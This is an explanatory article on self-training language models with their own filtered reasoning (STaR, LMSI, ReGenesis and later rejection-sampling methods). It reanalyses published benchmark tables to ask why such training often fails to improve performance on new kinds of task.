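# Why training a language model on its own filtered reasoning often fails to help on new kinds of task

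## How a model is trained on its own reasoning

To train a language model on its own reasoning, researchers have it write out its reasoning for a set of questions, keep the attempts that end in an accepted answer, and train the model on those. The best-known methods of this kind are STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner) and LMSI (Language Model Self-Improved), both from 2022. They usually raise the model's score on the kind of question covered in training. On other kinds of question, some tests show gains and others show losses, and researchers disagree about how large the losses are and what causes them.

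A language model generates text piece by piece, each time assigning a probability to every possible next piece. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, often billions of adjustable numbers, which get their values from a long first round of training on general text. *Fine-tuning* is a shorter, later round of training on a chosen set of examples. Each example pairs an input with a wanted output, and training adjusts the parameters to make that output more probable. The *starting model* is the model before fine-tuning on its own reasoning, and is the baseline for judging any gain or loss.

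A *rationale*, also called a chain of thought, is the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a question about how many cars are in a parking lot if there are three and two more arrive. A direct reply is "5", while a reply with a rationale states that there are three cars, that two more arrive, and that 3 + 2 = 5 before giving the answer.

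*Few-shot prompting* can get a model to write rationales without changing its parameters. The user puts a few solved questions before the new one, and the model continues the pattern. If the solved questions include rationales, the model writes one too. In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2022), PaLM-540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, solved 17.9% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, when the solved examples contained only answers. It solved 56.5% when they contained rationales.

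Fine-tuning a model on rationales takes thousands of them, and paying people to write them is expensive. Software templates can produce them at little cost, but only for problems with a known general solution. STaR was a way around this shortage of rationales.

### STaR

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, began with GPT-J, a public model with 6 billion parameters, and with datasets that had questions and correct answers but no rationales they could use. One was CommonsenseQA, whose five-option questions test everyday knowledge. Its training set holds 9,741 questions. The procedure runs in rounds:

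1. Place ten solved examples, each with a short rationale, in front of every training question.
2. Have the model write one rationale and one answer per question.
3. Compare each answer with the known correct one, and keep the rationale only if they match.
4. Put the failed questions to the model again, this time with the correct answer marked in the prompt, and keep the rationales that now arrive at it.
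5. Fine-tune the original GPT-J on everything kept.
6. Use the resulting model to write the next round's rationales, and continue until accuracy stops rising.

Step 3 is the *answer filter*. It checks only the final answer, so nobody has to check the reasoning. The working assumption is that rationales that lead to correct answers are better than those that don't, but faulty reasoning can also reach the right answer and pass the filter.

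Zelikman and colleagues connect this filter to reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts and a reward signal adjusts its parameters. Let the reward be 1 when the model's answer ŷ matches the known answer y, and 0 otherwise. The direction in which to move the parameters, summed over all questions x and averaged over the rationales r that the model might write, is then

∇J = Σ E[ 1(ŷ = y) · ∇ log p(ŷ, r | x) ]

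The term 1(ŷ = y) multiplies each attempt by one if its final answer is correct and by zero if not, so a wrong attempt contributes nothing, however close it came. Training on a correct attempt raises the probability of its entire text, including any bad sentences. STaR only approximates this formula, because it uses the model's single most probable output instead of random samples and takes several training steps on the same batch of text.

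Step 4, *rationalization*, lets the model learn from questions it got wrong by giving it the correct answer as a hint and having it write a rationale. Without this step, the model would learn only from questions it already answers correctly, and it would stop improving. One of the paper's examples asks where you put your grapes just before checking out, and the prompt marks "grocery cart" as correct. The model writes that the answer should be a place that holds groceries before checkout, and that a cart fits best. Zelikman and colleagues then delete the hint from the training example, as if the model had found the answer unaided. In the final CommonsenseQA run, ordinary attempts covered 78.2% of the training questions and rationalization added another 8.5%. On GSM8K, it added only 0.5% and barely changed the result.

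In step 5, each round fine-tunes the original model on a fresh set of rationales, rather than continuing from the previous round's model. This is meant to avoid overfitting, where a model learns the peculiarities of its training examples at the expense of the general skill.

With few-shot rationales, the starting model answered 36.6% of CommonsenseQA's held-out questions correctly. After STaR it answered 72.5%, or 68.8% without rationalization. *Answer-only fine-tuning*, which trains on questions and correct answers with no rationales, reached 60.0% even though it used the whole training set. GPT-3, which is about thirty times larger, reached 73.0% with answer-only fine-tuning. These results are old, and the starting model is tiny by present standards, but they drew interest because the model seemed to learn something from the rationales that it did not learn from the answers alone.

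### LMSI

STaR needs a correct answer for every training question. Huang and colleagues removed that requirement by letting the model's own attempts vote.

The vote comes from *self-consistency*, a technique Wang and colleagues had introduced earlier the same year. It samples several rationales for one question, with some randomness so that they differ, and takes the most common final answer. The idea is that sound reasoning can reach the same answer by different routes, while mistakes tend to lead to different answers. With 40 samples per question, self-consistency raised PaLM-540B's accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4% without any further training, but the model had to generate 40 times as much text for each question.

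LMSI turns the vote into training data. For each training question, PaLM-540B wrote 32 rationales. Huang and colleagues counted the final answers, accepted the most frequent one, and kept every rationale that reached it. They illustrate the filter with a restaurant bill. A family orders one appetizer at $10 and four entrees at $20 each, then tips 20%. Three of the sampled rationales run as follows:

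- The entrees cost $80 and the whole order $90. Multiplying by 1.2 to include the tip gives $108.
- The entrees cost $80, and 20% of that is $16. The total is $96.
- The order costs $90, and the tip is 20% of that, or $18. The total is $108.

The vote is two to one for $108, so the first and third rationales enter the training set and the filter discards the $96 rationale. That rationale leaves the appetizer out of both the bill and the tip, but the filter doesn't detect the mistake. It rejects $96 only because more attempts reached $108. If two of the three attempts had omitted the appetizer, the filter would have accepted $96 and discarded the correct rationale.

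Huang and colleagues checked the majority answers to the GSM8K training questions against the true answers, which they did not use for training, and found that larger majorities were more often right. LMSI keeps every rationale that leads to the winning answer, so a question with 30 agreeing attempts supplies 30 rationales, while one with only 10 supplies 10. Wrong answers that win the vote tend to have smaller majorities, so they add comparatively little to the training set.

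Before fine-tuning, the researchers rewrote each kept rationale into four training examples:

| Input | Output to learn |
|---|---|
| Solved examples with rationales, then the question | Rationale and answer |
| Solved examples with answers only, then the question | Answer only |
| The question, then "Let's think step by step." | Rationale and answer |
| The question alone | Answer only |

The mixture of formats is meant to keep the model from overfitting to one style of prompt or answer. If every training example opened with the same solved questions, the model might improve only when those questions preceded the new one. With 32 rationales and four formats, one question can yield up to 128 training examples, half of which contain no reasoning.

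Most of the improvement still depended on the reasoning. On GSM8K, the model scored 56.5% before training, using few-shot prompting with rationales. Training on the two answer-only formats alone raised that to 61.6%, and training on all four raised it to 73.5%. The trained model reached 73.5% with one rationale per question, nearly matching the 74.4% that the starting model reached by voting. LMSI had moved most of the benefit of voting into the model's parameters, at least for questions like those in the training set.

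### The same idea in current training

Engineers now usually call the procedure *rejection sampling fine-tuning*. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) defines it as sampling several solutions to a problem and keeping only those with correct final answers. It became a standard stage in training reasoning models after DeepSeek described its use in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek sampled several responses per question from a version of the model that had already gone through reinforcement learning, kept the correct ones, and removed those whose reasoning mixed languages or was hard to read. This left about 600,000 reasoning examples. The company added about 200,000 examples of other kinds and fine-tuned its base model on the whole set.

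Tencent's Robotics X team used a more elaborate version to train a model for robots and other machines that act in physical space (*Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0*, 2026). Here too, a version of the model that had just been through reinforcement learning wrote the rationales, four per question. The team required an answer that scored well enough against the reference answer, as STaR does, and favoured questions on which the attempts agreed, which is close to LMSI's vote. It also had a language model grade the reasoning itself for coherence, repetition and use of the image, which neither of the 2022 methods did. About one million rationales passed these filters.

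The team then fine-tuned the original pretrained model, as in STaR's step 5. It did this to avoid carrying over the narrow range of outputs from the version trained with reinforcement learning. The finished model scored well on 38 benchmarks, but it had gone through another stage of reinforcement learning by then, so those scores do not isolate what the rationales contributed.

Filtering can make a large difference. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) compares two copies of Zhipu's model GLM-4.6, each fine-tuned on 1,181 self-generated records of long multi-step tasks. The copy trained on filtered records averaged 0.421 across a set of benchmarks, while the one trained on unfiltered records averaged 0.205, lower than the model scored before this training.

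Later methods build on LMSI. In one of them, *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026), the model receives no correct answers and no outside help. It samples several solutions, checks them through a series of verification prompts, and learns from the ones that pass. Other pipelines now use a model's own text differently. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek trained more than ten specialist models and then merged their abilities into one model. That model wrote its own attempts, and training moved its probabilities for each next piece of text towards those of the specialists. This stage had no filter for keeping or discarding whole attempts.

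### In-domain, out-of-domain and transfer

Every STaR and LMSI score given so far is *in-domain*, meaning it comes from held-out questions in a dataset that also supplied training questions. A test is *out-of-domain* (OOD) when its dataset contributed nothing to the training. *Transfer* is the change in out-of-domain accuracy from the starting model to the trained one, in percentage points. For example, if a model answers 60% of a set of legal questions correctly before fine-tuning on its own rationales for arithmetic, and 57% afterward, transfer is −3 points, regardless of how its arithmetic accuracy changed.

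A dataset counts as out-of-domain if the model was not trained on it, however similar or different it is to the training data. Huang and colleagues trained one model on questions from six datasets covering arithmetic, commonsense questions and natural language inference, which means judging whether one sentence follows from another. They reported gains on all six of the other datasets they tested, which belong to the same three broad types. SVAMP consists of arithmetic word problems, much like GSM8K, and ANLI-A1 is an easier counterpart to two inference datasets used in training. Huang and colleagues describe only three of the six test datasets (AQUA, StrategyQA and RTE) as significantly different from anything the model had trained on.

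Even when this training doesn't help on new kinds of task, it can help on harder or longer problems of a familiar kind. Zelikman and colleagues also ran STaR on addition, where the rationale is a scratchpad that records each column's sum and carry. GPT-J began with under 1% accuracy on two-digit sums. After 16 rounds it reached 89.5% overall on sums of one to five digits, compared with 76.3% when fine-tuned on answers alone. After the researchers added longer sums to the training, the model also solved many sums of nine and ten digits, though it had not trained on sums of those lengths.

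The paper calls these longer sums out-of-distribution problems, and the result does extend what the model had practised. But a ten-digit sum uses the same column-by-column carrying as a five-digit one, with more repetitions. Carrying doesn't help a model answer a commonsense question, such as where grapes go before checkout. The dispute over transfer is about moving from one kind of task to another in this way.

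## What the transfer tests found

Much of the disagreement over transfer comes from two studies. Huang and colleagues trained PaLM-540B with LMSI and found that its accuracy rose on all six unseen benchmarks they tried. Two years later, Peng, Xia and colleagues (2024) reported in *ReGenesis* that existing methods such as STaR lowered accuracy on unseen tasks by about 4.6% on average. They reported that their own method, also called ReGenesis, raised it by about 6.1%. In that method, the model writes its rationales from general problem-solving guidelines.

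In the detailed results of the paper that reports the 4.6% decline, STaR gains slightly on average. Most of the decline comes from a comparison method that uses no rationales, so the figure is misleading as a description of STaR.

### The ReGenesis experiment

Peng and colleagues started from Mistral-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model already tuned to follow instructions, and trained a separate copy on each of five datasets. Two of the datasets cover mathematics (GSM8K and NumGLUE), one covers logical reasoning about short passages (ReClor), and two contain science and commonsense questions (ARC-Challenge and StrategyQA).

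The researchers then tested every copy on the same six out-of-domain datasets. ASDIV, SVAMP and AQUA test mathematics, ANLI tests natural language inference, and OpenBookQA asks elementary science questions. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of difficult tasks, which the study classifies as logic. Five training sets and six test sets make 30 train-test pairs for each method. Both before and after training, the model wrote 15 rationales for each test question, and its most common answer was scored.

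The study compares four ways of training:

- Answer-only fine-tuning, on questions and correct answers.
- LMSI with known answers. The model wrote 32 rationales per question, and the researchers kept up to five that reached the correct answer.
- STaR, which follows nearly the same steps with different worked examples in the prompt, and adds rationalization for questions the model failed.
- ReGenesis.

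Peng and colleagues used modified versions of the two older methods, STaR and LMSI. STaR as they describe it has one round, whereas the original repeats until accuracy stops rising. Their transfer results for LMSI come from a version that checks rationales against known answers, although LMSI was designed to work without them. They also trained models with LMSI's original majority vote, but reported only in-domain scores for those.

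The figures below are each method's mean transfer over the six test sets, in percentage points. They are calculated from the paper's table of results, since the paper does not report these averages.

| Trained on | Answers only | LMSI with known answers | STaR | ReGenesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | −12.5 | −2.0 | −0.9 | +7.6 |
| NumGLUE | −13.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 | +4.6 |
| ReClor | −10.9 | −1.2 | +1.4 | +4.5 |
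| ARC-Challenge | −13.8 | −3.4 | +2.9 | +5.7 |
| StrategyQA | −4.0 | −7.7 | +1.4 | +6.4 |
| **All 30 pairs** | **−11.0** | **−3.1** | **+0.8** | **+5.7** |
| Pairs that improved | 5 | 8 | 17 | 28 |

The pooled average for the three existing methods is −4.4 points, close to the reported 4.6% decline. Answer-only fine-tuning accounts for about five sixths of that net loss. The two methods that train on rationales average −1.1 points, and STaR, the only method the paper names when it states the decline, averages +0.8. The paper also reports an average fall of 4.6% on BIG-Bench Hard alone, after mathematical training with the two rationale methods, but the match may be a coincidence. ReGenesis averages +5.7 points, a little under the reported 6.1%.

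So the headline decline mostly reflects training on bare answers, which here badly hurt performance even in-domain. The copy trained on GSM8K answers fell from 60.0% to 15.2% on GSM8K's own test questions, presumably because it had learned to reply with a number instead of working the problem out. It also fell from 75.4% to 40.0% on SVAMP, which contains similar problems. Because this copy lost most of its ability on the task it was trained on, its scores are weak evidence about whether reasoning skills carry over to new tasks.

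LMSI with known answers lowered scores overall, but the losses were uneven. Two results account for over 40% of its net loss. After training on StrategyQA, which has yes-or-no questions, scores fell by 20.9 points on ASDIV and 18.6 on SVAMP. STaR had the same model write rationales for the same StrategyQA questions, and both methods kept only those that reached the correct answer, yet STaR raised scores by 2.6 points on ASDIV and 0.8 on SVAMP. The opposite results suggest that details of the procedure, such as which worked examples are in the prompt, matter a good deal.

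STaR raised accuracy by an average of 9.7 points on in-domain tasks, with more than half of the total gain coming from NumGLUE, but by only 0.8 points on out-of-domain tasks. By these figures, STaR training mostly failed to help on new tasks. This finding is weaker than the decline described in the paper's summary, but more interesting, because the model had clearly learned something from its rationales.

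### Where STaR gains and loses

An average near zero can hide large movements in both directions. These are STaR's 30 results, as changes from the starting model's score:

| Trained on | ASDIV | SVAMP | AQUA | BIG-Bench Hard | ANLI | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Starting score (%)* | *77.2* | *75.4* | *41.3* | *60.8* | *38.4* | *75.6* |
| GSM8K | +2.4 | −3.9 | +5.6 | −13.4 | +6.6 | −2.8 |
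| NumGLUE | +2.4 | +0.7 | −4.3 | −2.3 | +3.5 | −4.0 |
| ReClor | −1.1 | −0.8 | +4.8 | −0.2 | +4.1 | +1.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | −0.2 | +0.8 | −0.7 | −0.1 | +9.0 | +8.6 |
| StrategyQA | +2.6 | +0.8 | +2.0 | +2.1 | −1.1 | +1.8 |

Peng and colleagues think the older rationale methods improve almost only on tests close to the training data, and get worse on tests further away. The results from mathematical training give this some support. After training on GSM8K or NumGLUE, STaR gains an average of 0.5 points on the three other mathematical tests and loses an average of 2.1 points on logic, inference and science questions.

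The average of −2.1 depends heavily on one result, a 13.4-point fall on BIG-Bench Hard after training on GSM8K. The other five results average +0.2. The fall is also hard to treat as a general effect of learning from arithmetic rationales, because LMSI with known answers, which was also trained on correct GSM8K rationales from the same model, lost only 1.3 points there. However, the two sets of rationales differed in the worked examples used to generate them and in how they marked the final answer.

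OpenBookQA provides better evidence that accuracy falls on tasks unlike the training data. Both rationale methods lost between 2.4 and 4.0 points on it after training on either mathematical dataset. These losses are modest but consistent. STaR's largest gain on OpenBookQA, 8.6 points, came after training on ARC-Challenge, which also consists of multiple-choice science questions.

ANLI is an exception to the pattern, because it tests whether one sentence follows from another, which has little in common with arithmetic, yet STaR gained 6.6 points on it after training on GSM8K and 3.5 after NumGLUE. STaR's largest gain in the table, 9.0 points, was also on ANLI, after training on science questions. The starting model scored 38.4% on ANLI, where guessing among the three possible answers would give about 33%, so it had plenty of room to improve. STaR's positive average also depends on ANLI, because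 the other 25 results average only +0.1 points.

The distance effect is mild when all the pairs are grouped by type. Nine pairs match a training set with a test of the same broad kind: mathematics with mathematics, logic with logic, or commonsense and science with each other. STaR averages +1.5 points on those and +0.5 on the remaining 21. The 30 results come from only five trained models, so one unusual model affects six results. A smaller test in the same paper, with Llama-3-8B trained on NumGLUE, also gave mixed results, with STaR's score falling on three of the six test sets.

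### The gains of PaLM-540B

To test transfer, Huang and colleagues trained a single copy of PaLM-540B on combined rationales from six datasets: GSM8K, DROP (reading passages with numerical questions), ARC-Challenge, OpenBookQA, and two harder parts of ANLI. They tested it on six other benchmarks, giving it a few worked examples and taking one answer per question.

| Test set | Kind of question | Before (%) | After (%) | Change |
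|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQUA | Algebra, multiple choice | 35.8 | 39.0 | +3.2 |
| StrategyQA | Commonsense, yes or no | 75.3 | 77.8 | +2.5 |
| RTE | Inference | 79.1 | 80.1 | +1.0 |
| SVAMP | Arithmetic word problems | 79.0 | 82.8 | +3.8 |
| ANLI-A1 | Inference | 68.8 | 79.2 | +10.4 |
| MNLI (two test sets) | Inference | 72.0 / 74.0 | 81.8 / 82.2 | +9.8 / +8.2 |

All of the scores rose, but the largest gains were on the tests closest to the training data. Scores on SVAMP, ANLI-A1 and MNLI, which requires the same three-way judgement as ANLI, rose by an average of 7.7 points, counting the two MNLI sets as one. Scores on the three more distant tests, AQUA, StrategyQA and RTE, rose by an average of 2.2 points.

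The prompts may have widened that gap. Huang and colleagues used the GSM8K worked examples for SVAMP, and the ones from the harder parts of ANLI for ANLI-A1 and MNLI. One of LMSI's four training formats puts those examples before the question, so the trained model had already seen the opening of these test prompts many times, whereas AQUA, StrategyQA and RTE each had their own worked examples. The scores don't show how much of the gap comes from familiar questions and how much from a familiar prompt.

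Even the three more distant tests are of the same broad kinds as the training data. The experiment therefore doesn't measure transfer from one kind of reasoning to another, as testing on BIG-Bench Hard after training on GSM8K alone does.

The LMSI and ReGenesis studies are easier to reconcile than their summaries suggest. After LMSI training, PaLM-540B gained about 2 points on tests of a familiar kind from a less familiar dataset. After STaR training, Mistral gained about 1.5 points on the nine same-type pairs in the ReGenesis study. Both gains are small, and the evidence is too weak to say confidently that one is larger than the other.

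The results of Huang and colleagues still conflict with those of Peng and colleagues on two unseen tests, AQUA and SVAMP. In the Huang study, PaLM-540B trained with LMSI gained 3.2 points on AQUA and 3.8 on SVAMP. In the Peng study, Mistral trained on GSM8K with the known-answer version of LMSI lost 10.2 points on AQUA and 3.2 on SVAMP.

Some of this conflict already appears on the tasks used for training. LMSI with majority voting raised PaLM-540B's accuracy on ARC-Challenge from 88.7% to 89.8%, with answers chosen by vote over several rationales both before and after training. The same kind of training lowered Mistral's accuracy on ARC-Challenge from 80.6% to 71.7%, and it also lowered Mistral's scores on ReClor and StrategyQA when the model was trained and tested on the same dataset. Filtering by known answers instead of by vote reduced the loss on ARC-Challenge, but accuracy still fell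 to 77.5%. If training makes a model worse at the kind of question it practised, its poor results on other tasks need no special explanation.

### How the two designs differ

The studies differ in almost every part of the design that could affect transfer.

| | Huang and colleagues | Peng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | PaLM-540B, pretrained on general text | Mistral-7B-Instruct, already tuned to follow instructions |
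| Training data | Six datasets together | One dataset at a time |
| Answer filter | Majority vote | Known correct answers |
| Rationales kept per question | Up to 32 | Up to 5 |
| Training formats | Four, two of them without reasoning | One, with reasoning |
| Prompt at test time | Worked examples with rationales | An instruction to solve the problem step by step |
| Answer scored | From one rationale | Most common of 15 |
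| Unseen tests | Same broad kinds as the training data | Same and different kinds |

PaLM-540B is about 77 times the size of Mistral-7B, and its training data covered three broad kinds of task instead of one. Either difference could plausibly improve transfer, and the mixture of four training formats might help too. Wrong final answers are an unlikely cause of the difference in results, because Huang and colleagues reported gains despite including some in their training data, while Peng and colleagues excluded them and saw losses with LMSI. This comparison doesn't show how much faulty reasoning got through each filter.

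The two studies differ in all of these ways at once, so comparing them can't show which differences mattered. A decisive test would train a small model on the mixed data or a large one on a single dataset, but neither study reports such a test for STaR or LMSI.

### Later tests of STaR

Researchers developing newer methods often use STaR as a baseline, and some report how well it transfers to new kinds of task. Results since 2025 range from severe losses to moderate gains.

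Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Self-Improved Reasoners Benefit from Model Merging*, found the severe losses. They had three small models write several solutions to problems from GSM8K and MATH, a set of harder competition problems, and fine-tuned each model on its own correct solutions. This baseline follows STaR without the rationalization step. The table gives accuracy on unseen datasets before and after the first round of training. These results don't include the paper's remedy, which blends the trained model with the original.

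| Test set | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP | 7.3 → 35.8 | 77.7 → 59.0 | 39.6 → 30.1 |
| ASDIV | 8.7 → 51.4 | 82.8 → 72.5 | 51.9 → 42.9 |
| MathQA | 37.9 → 29.5 | 62.5 → 24.9 | – |
| MMLU-STEM | 34.2 → 34.6 | 53.6 → 40.1 | – |

Seven of the ten scores fall. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's losses average 20 points, far more than any loss from STaR in the ReGenesis study. These losses are hard to attribute to differences between the training and test tasks, since the models trained on mathematics and SVAMP, ASDIV and MathQA are all mathematical. Only MMLU-STEM, which covers science and technical subjects, differs much from the training material.

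The smallest model shows very large gains on SVAMP and ASDIV, but its starting scores look odd. It answered only 7.3% of SVAMP's simple word problems correctly, but 37.9% of the harder, multiple-choice questions on MathQA. It may already have been able to do much of the arithmetic and learned from the training how to present an answer. Conversely, the 1.5-billion-parameter model may have become worse at presenting answers on MathQA, where its score fell to 24.9%, close to the 20% expected from guessing among five options. Yuan and colleagues interpret the losses as memorization of the training data at the expense of general reasoning, but the scores alone can't rule out a change in how the models present their answers.

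A more recent study, *Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026), found gains. It trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics for three rounds of 256 problems each. One version kept solutions that matched the correct answer, as STaR does, and another kept those that agreed with the majority answer, as LMSI does. Both versions then answered 200 questions from MMLU-Redux, a corrected edition of a multiple-choice exam that covers many academic subjects, most of them outside mathematics.

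Xu and colleagues ran this test three times on the same trained models. Both versions beat the starting model every time, the STaR version by 6.3, 7.0 and 2.0 points and the majority-vote version by 10.6, 2.0 and 1.5. But the starting model's score varied between 55.0% and 64.5% across runs, a wider range than most of the gains, so a single run would have been an unreliable guide to their size. In the second run, the STaR version correctly answered 25 questions that the starting model had missed, and missed 11 that the starting model had got right, a difference that would rarely arise by chance. They put the typical gain across all six measurements closer to 4 points than 10.

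This is the clearest recent case of mathematical self-training helping, or at least not hurting, on other kinds of question. But the training was light. It used at most 768 problems and adjusted a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. Yuan and colleagues used thousands of problems and smaller, older models. Their results and those of Xu and colleagues could both be correct, and the difference could come from how far the training moved each model from its starting point.

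STaR doesn't always improve a model even on its training task, which sometimes explains the lack of transfer. *AdaSTaR* (2025) reports that no STaR-based method improved Llama 3.2 3B on GSM8K, so its experiments there used a Qwen model instead. They also turned rationalization off for mathematics because it lowered accuracy.

In *EpiCaR*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) ran three rounds of STaR on the MATH dataset with six models from the Llama-3 and Qwen-3 families. All three Llama models changed by less than 0.2 points on MATH itself. The two larger Qwen models gained 2.5 and 3.7 points, and the smallest lost 3.3. The trained Llama models would probably change little on an unseen task too, but we could not tell from that whether reasoning skills carry over, because the training had hardly changed their performance on MATH.

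Yuan and colleagues also found that self-training made some models worse on reasoning tasks, usually models that already performed well. Such a model has little left to learn from its own correct solutions, but fine-tuning still changes its parameters, so it can lose accuracy on other tasks without gaining much on the one it was trained on.

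## First explanation: the rationales are too narrow and too alike

ReGenesis raised accuracy on 28 of the 30 train-test pairs in the 2024 study, while STaR raised it on 17, from the same starting model and the same questions. Peng and colleagues attribute the difference to the training texts. They think the rationales that STaR and LMSI produce are too specific to one dataset and too similar to each other, so a model trained on them learns how to solve that dataset's problems but learns few ways of thinking that help on other tasks.

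### The trouble with fixed worked examples

STaR and LMSI put the same few solved examples in front of every question from a dataset, and the model imitates them. These examples can share a strong pattern. In the LMSI prompt for StrategyQA, all six state a few facts, draw a conclusion that begins with "Thus", and end with yes or no. In one, the question is whether a pear would sink in water, and the answer gives the density of a pear, states that objects less dense than water float, and concludes that the pear would float.

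The model then writes 32 rationales per question. Random sampling varies the wording, but the rationales still tend to follow the form of the examples. The answer filter doesn't correct this, because it checks only the final answer. Fine-tuning makes the model even more likely to use that form, and it may then do so where the form doesn't fit, such as on a word problem that needs several calculations in order.

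Fixed examples could be why LMSI lost heavily on arithmetic after training on StrategyQA. But STaR also uses them and lost nothing on the same tests, so they don't always do harm.

The hypothesis also combines two claims, that the rationales lack general guidance and that they lack variety. Either could be true without the other, since a set of rationales could use many methods that all belong to arithmetic, or apply one general method to everything. ReGenesis adds both general guidance and variety, so we can't tell from its success which of them helped.

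### How ReGenesis writes a rationale

ReGenesis replaces the worked examples with 25 general guidelines. One is the question "How can I break down this problem into smaller, more manageable parts?" Others tell the model to use critical, creative, reflective or systems thinking, or to think step by step. Some don't suit school questions well. One suggests devising an experiment, and three refer to a "current best solution", which a new question doesn't have.

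Peng and colleagues illustrate the method with a GSM8K question about overtime pay. Tina earns $18 an hour, and one and a half times that for any hours beyond eight in a shift. She works ten hours a day for five days, and the question asks for her total pay. One of the 25 guidelines suggests making a list of ideas for solving the problem. The model takes it through four stages:

1. It rewrites the guideline to suit the question, without solving anything. The new version advises listing ideas for understanding the wage and overtime rules, then applying each one to calculate the pay.
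2. It turns this advice into an outline, still without solving the question. The outline starts with understanding the rules and goes on to determining the number of shifts.
3. It follows the outline to write a full rationale, which begins with Tina's hourly wage and daily hours and ends at $990. (Each day brings eight hours at $18 and two at $27, or $198.)
4. The answer filter compares $990 with the known answer and keeps the rationale. An attempt that ignored overtime would have reached $900 and failed.

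The other 24 guidelines go through the same stages, so the model generates 75 pieces of text per question. The researchers randomly pick up to five of the rationales that pass. Accuracy on the GSM8K and StrategyQA test questions rose as they increased this number from one to five, although that also gave the model more text to train on.

If no rationale passes, the model tries again and is given the correct answer, but only while it adapts the guideline and writes the outline. In STaR's rationalization, the model is given the answer while it writes the rationale itself, which makes it easier to reach the known answer through bad reasoning. The second attempt raised the share of training questions with a usable rationale from 96.2% to 99.4%, averaged over the five datasets.

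The final training examples contain only the question, the finished rationale and the answer. Peng and colleagues leave out the guidelines and outlines, so the model has to learn any general strategy from rationales about wages or chemistry.

The filter also changes the mix of strategies, because some guidelines work better than others. On GSM8K, Mistral-7B answered 53.5% of questions correctly when told to break the problem down, and 20.3% when told to think creatively. The first guideline therefore accounted for 4.6% of the rationales that passed the filter and the second for 1.8%, where an even split would give 4% each. The mix was less even on ARC-Challenge, where the shares of five listed guidelines ranged from 1.7% to 6.4%. Peng and colleagues suggest that this is why STaR comes close to ReGenesis on that dataset.

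The transfer results only partly support this. ReGenesis's lead over STaR is smallest after training on ARC-Challenge, at 2.8 points. But it is largest after training on GSM8K, at 8.5 points, even though GSM8K's mix is the second least even of the five datasets by the same five guidelines.

### Counting the strategies

To see whether the strategies still appear in the finished rationales, Peng and colleagues took 500 rationales from each method's NumGLUE training data. They had Mistral-7B, the model they were training, name the general strategy behind each one and then group its labels. It found five groups for STaR and ten for ReGenesis. The table pairs groups with similar names.

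| STaR | ReGenesis |
|---|---|
| Direct calculation and simplification | Mathematical and analytical calculation |
| Algebra and formulas | Logic and formulas |
| Chemical reactions | Chemical problems |
| Decomposition and step-by-step calculation | Decomposition; step-by-step process |
| Logical reasoning and pattern recognition | – |
| – | Reflective thinking |
| – | Systematic thinking |
| – | Questioning assumptions and critical thinking |
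| – | Sequential and chronological analysis |
| – | Information extraction |

They repeated the analysis on OpenBookQA, using answers from the two models trained on NumGLUE. The STaR model's answers fell into four groups and the ReGenesis model's into seven. The STaR model had lost 4.0 points on this test and the ReGenesis model had gained 4.2. In this case at least, the model with more groups also transferred better.

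The counts are weak evidence of different reasoning, though. In the example of systematic thinking, the question is how much sodium bicarbonate reacts with a given amount of hydrochloric acid. The rationale includes steps on feedback loops and a holistic solution, but the answer comes from the one-to-one ratio between the two substances. A STaR rationale for a similar question, about methane and chlorine, uses the same kind of ratio without the extra steps. In the example of reflective thinking, a headmaster starts in May and leaves two months later. The rationale includes school calendars of 10, 11 and 13 months before reaching the answer, July.

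The labels also have problems. For the sodium bicarbonate rationale, Mistral's label repeats the original systems-thinking guideline word for word, including a grammatical slip. Peng and colleagues say that they gave the model no information about the guidelines at this stage, and take such matches as a sign that the strategies had survived. But a model could hardly reconstruct two long sentences exactly from a rationale about chemistry, so it may have seen the guideline during its original training. On OpenBookQA, two of the seven ReGenesis groups use the same example question with the same label, so they look like one group counted twice. The paper also doesn't give the size of any group, and a method could have ten groups with nearly all its rationales in one.

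Peng and colleagues also compare individual GSM8K answers that the ReGenesis model got right and the STaR model got wrong. In one problem, Alice sees three clouds on Monday, and the number doubles each day through Friday. Peng and colleagues credit ReGenesis with identifying a pattern, but both models list the same five numbers, 3, 6, 12, 24 and 48. The STaR model then adds them up to 83 instead of 93, an arithmetic error that doesn't suggest it lacked a strategy.

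### Removing one stage at a time

Firmer evidence comes from an ablation, in which researchers remove one part of a method and measure what is lost. Peng and colleagues ran two shortened versions of ReGenesis on GSM8K. In one, the model adapted each guideline and then wrote the rationale without an outline. In the other, it wrote outlines from the general guidelines without adapting them. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's scores on the six out-of-domain tests.

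| Training | GSM8K (%) | BIG-Bench Hard (%) | Mean of six OOD tests (%) | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.0 | 60.8 | 61.5 | – |
| STaR | 66.0 | 47.4 | 60.5 | −0.9 |
| ReGenesis without outlines | 66.2 | 53.4 | 62.5 | +1.1 |
| ReGenesis without adaptation | 70.0 | 57.9 | 63.7 | +2.2 |
| Full ReGenesis | 76.6 | 69.3 | 69.0 | +7.6 |

A variety of guidelines alone is not enough. The version without outlines still used all 25 guidelines, each adapted to the question, but it transferred only two points better than STaR and did no better on GSM8K itself.

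Supporters of the explanation could reasonably reply that a guideline may have little effect on a rationale without an outline. The rationales in this version would then have been nearly as alike as STaR's, and its poor transfer would be what the hypothesis predicts. Checking this would require measuring how varied the shortened versions' rationales are, but the paper reports the clustering only for the full method. The outlines might also help for a reason unrelated to variety, such as making the reasoning more orderly.

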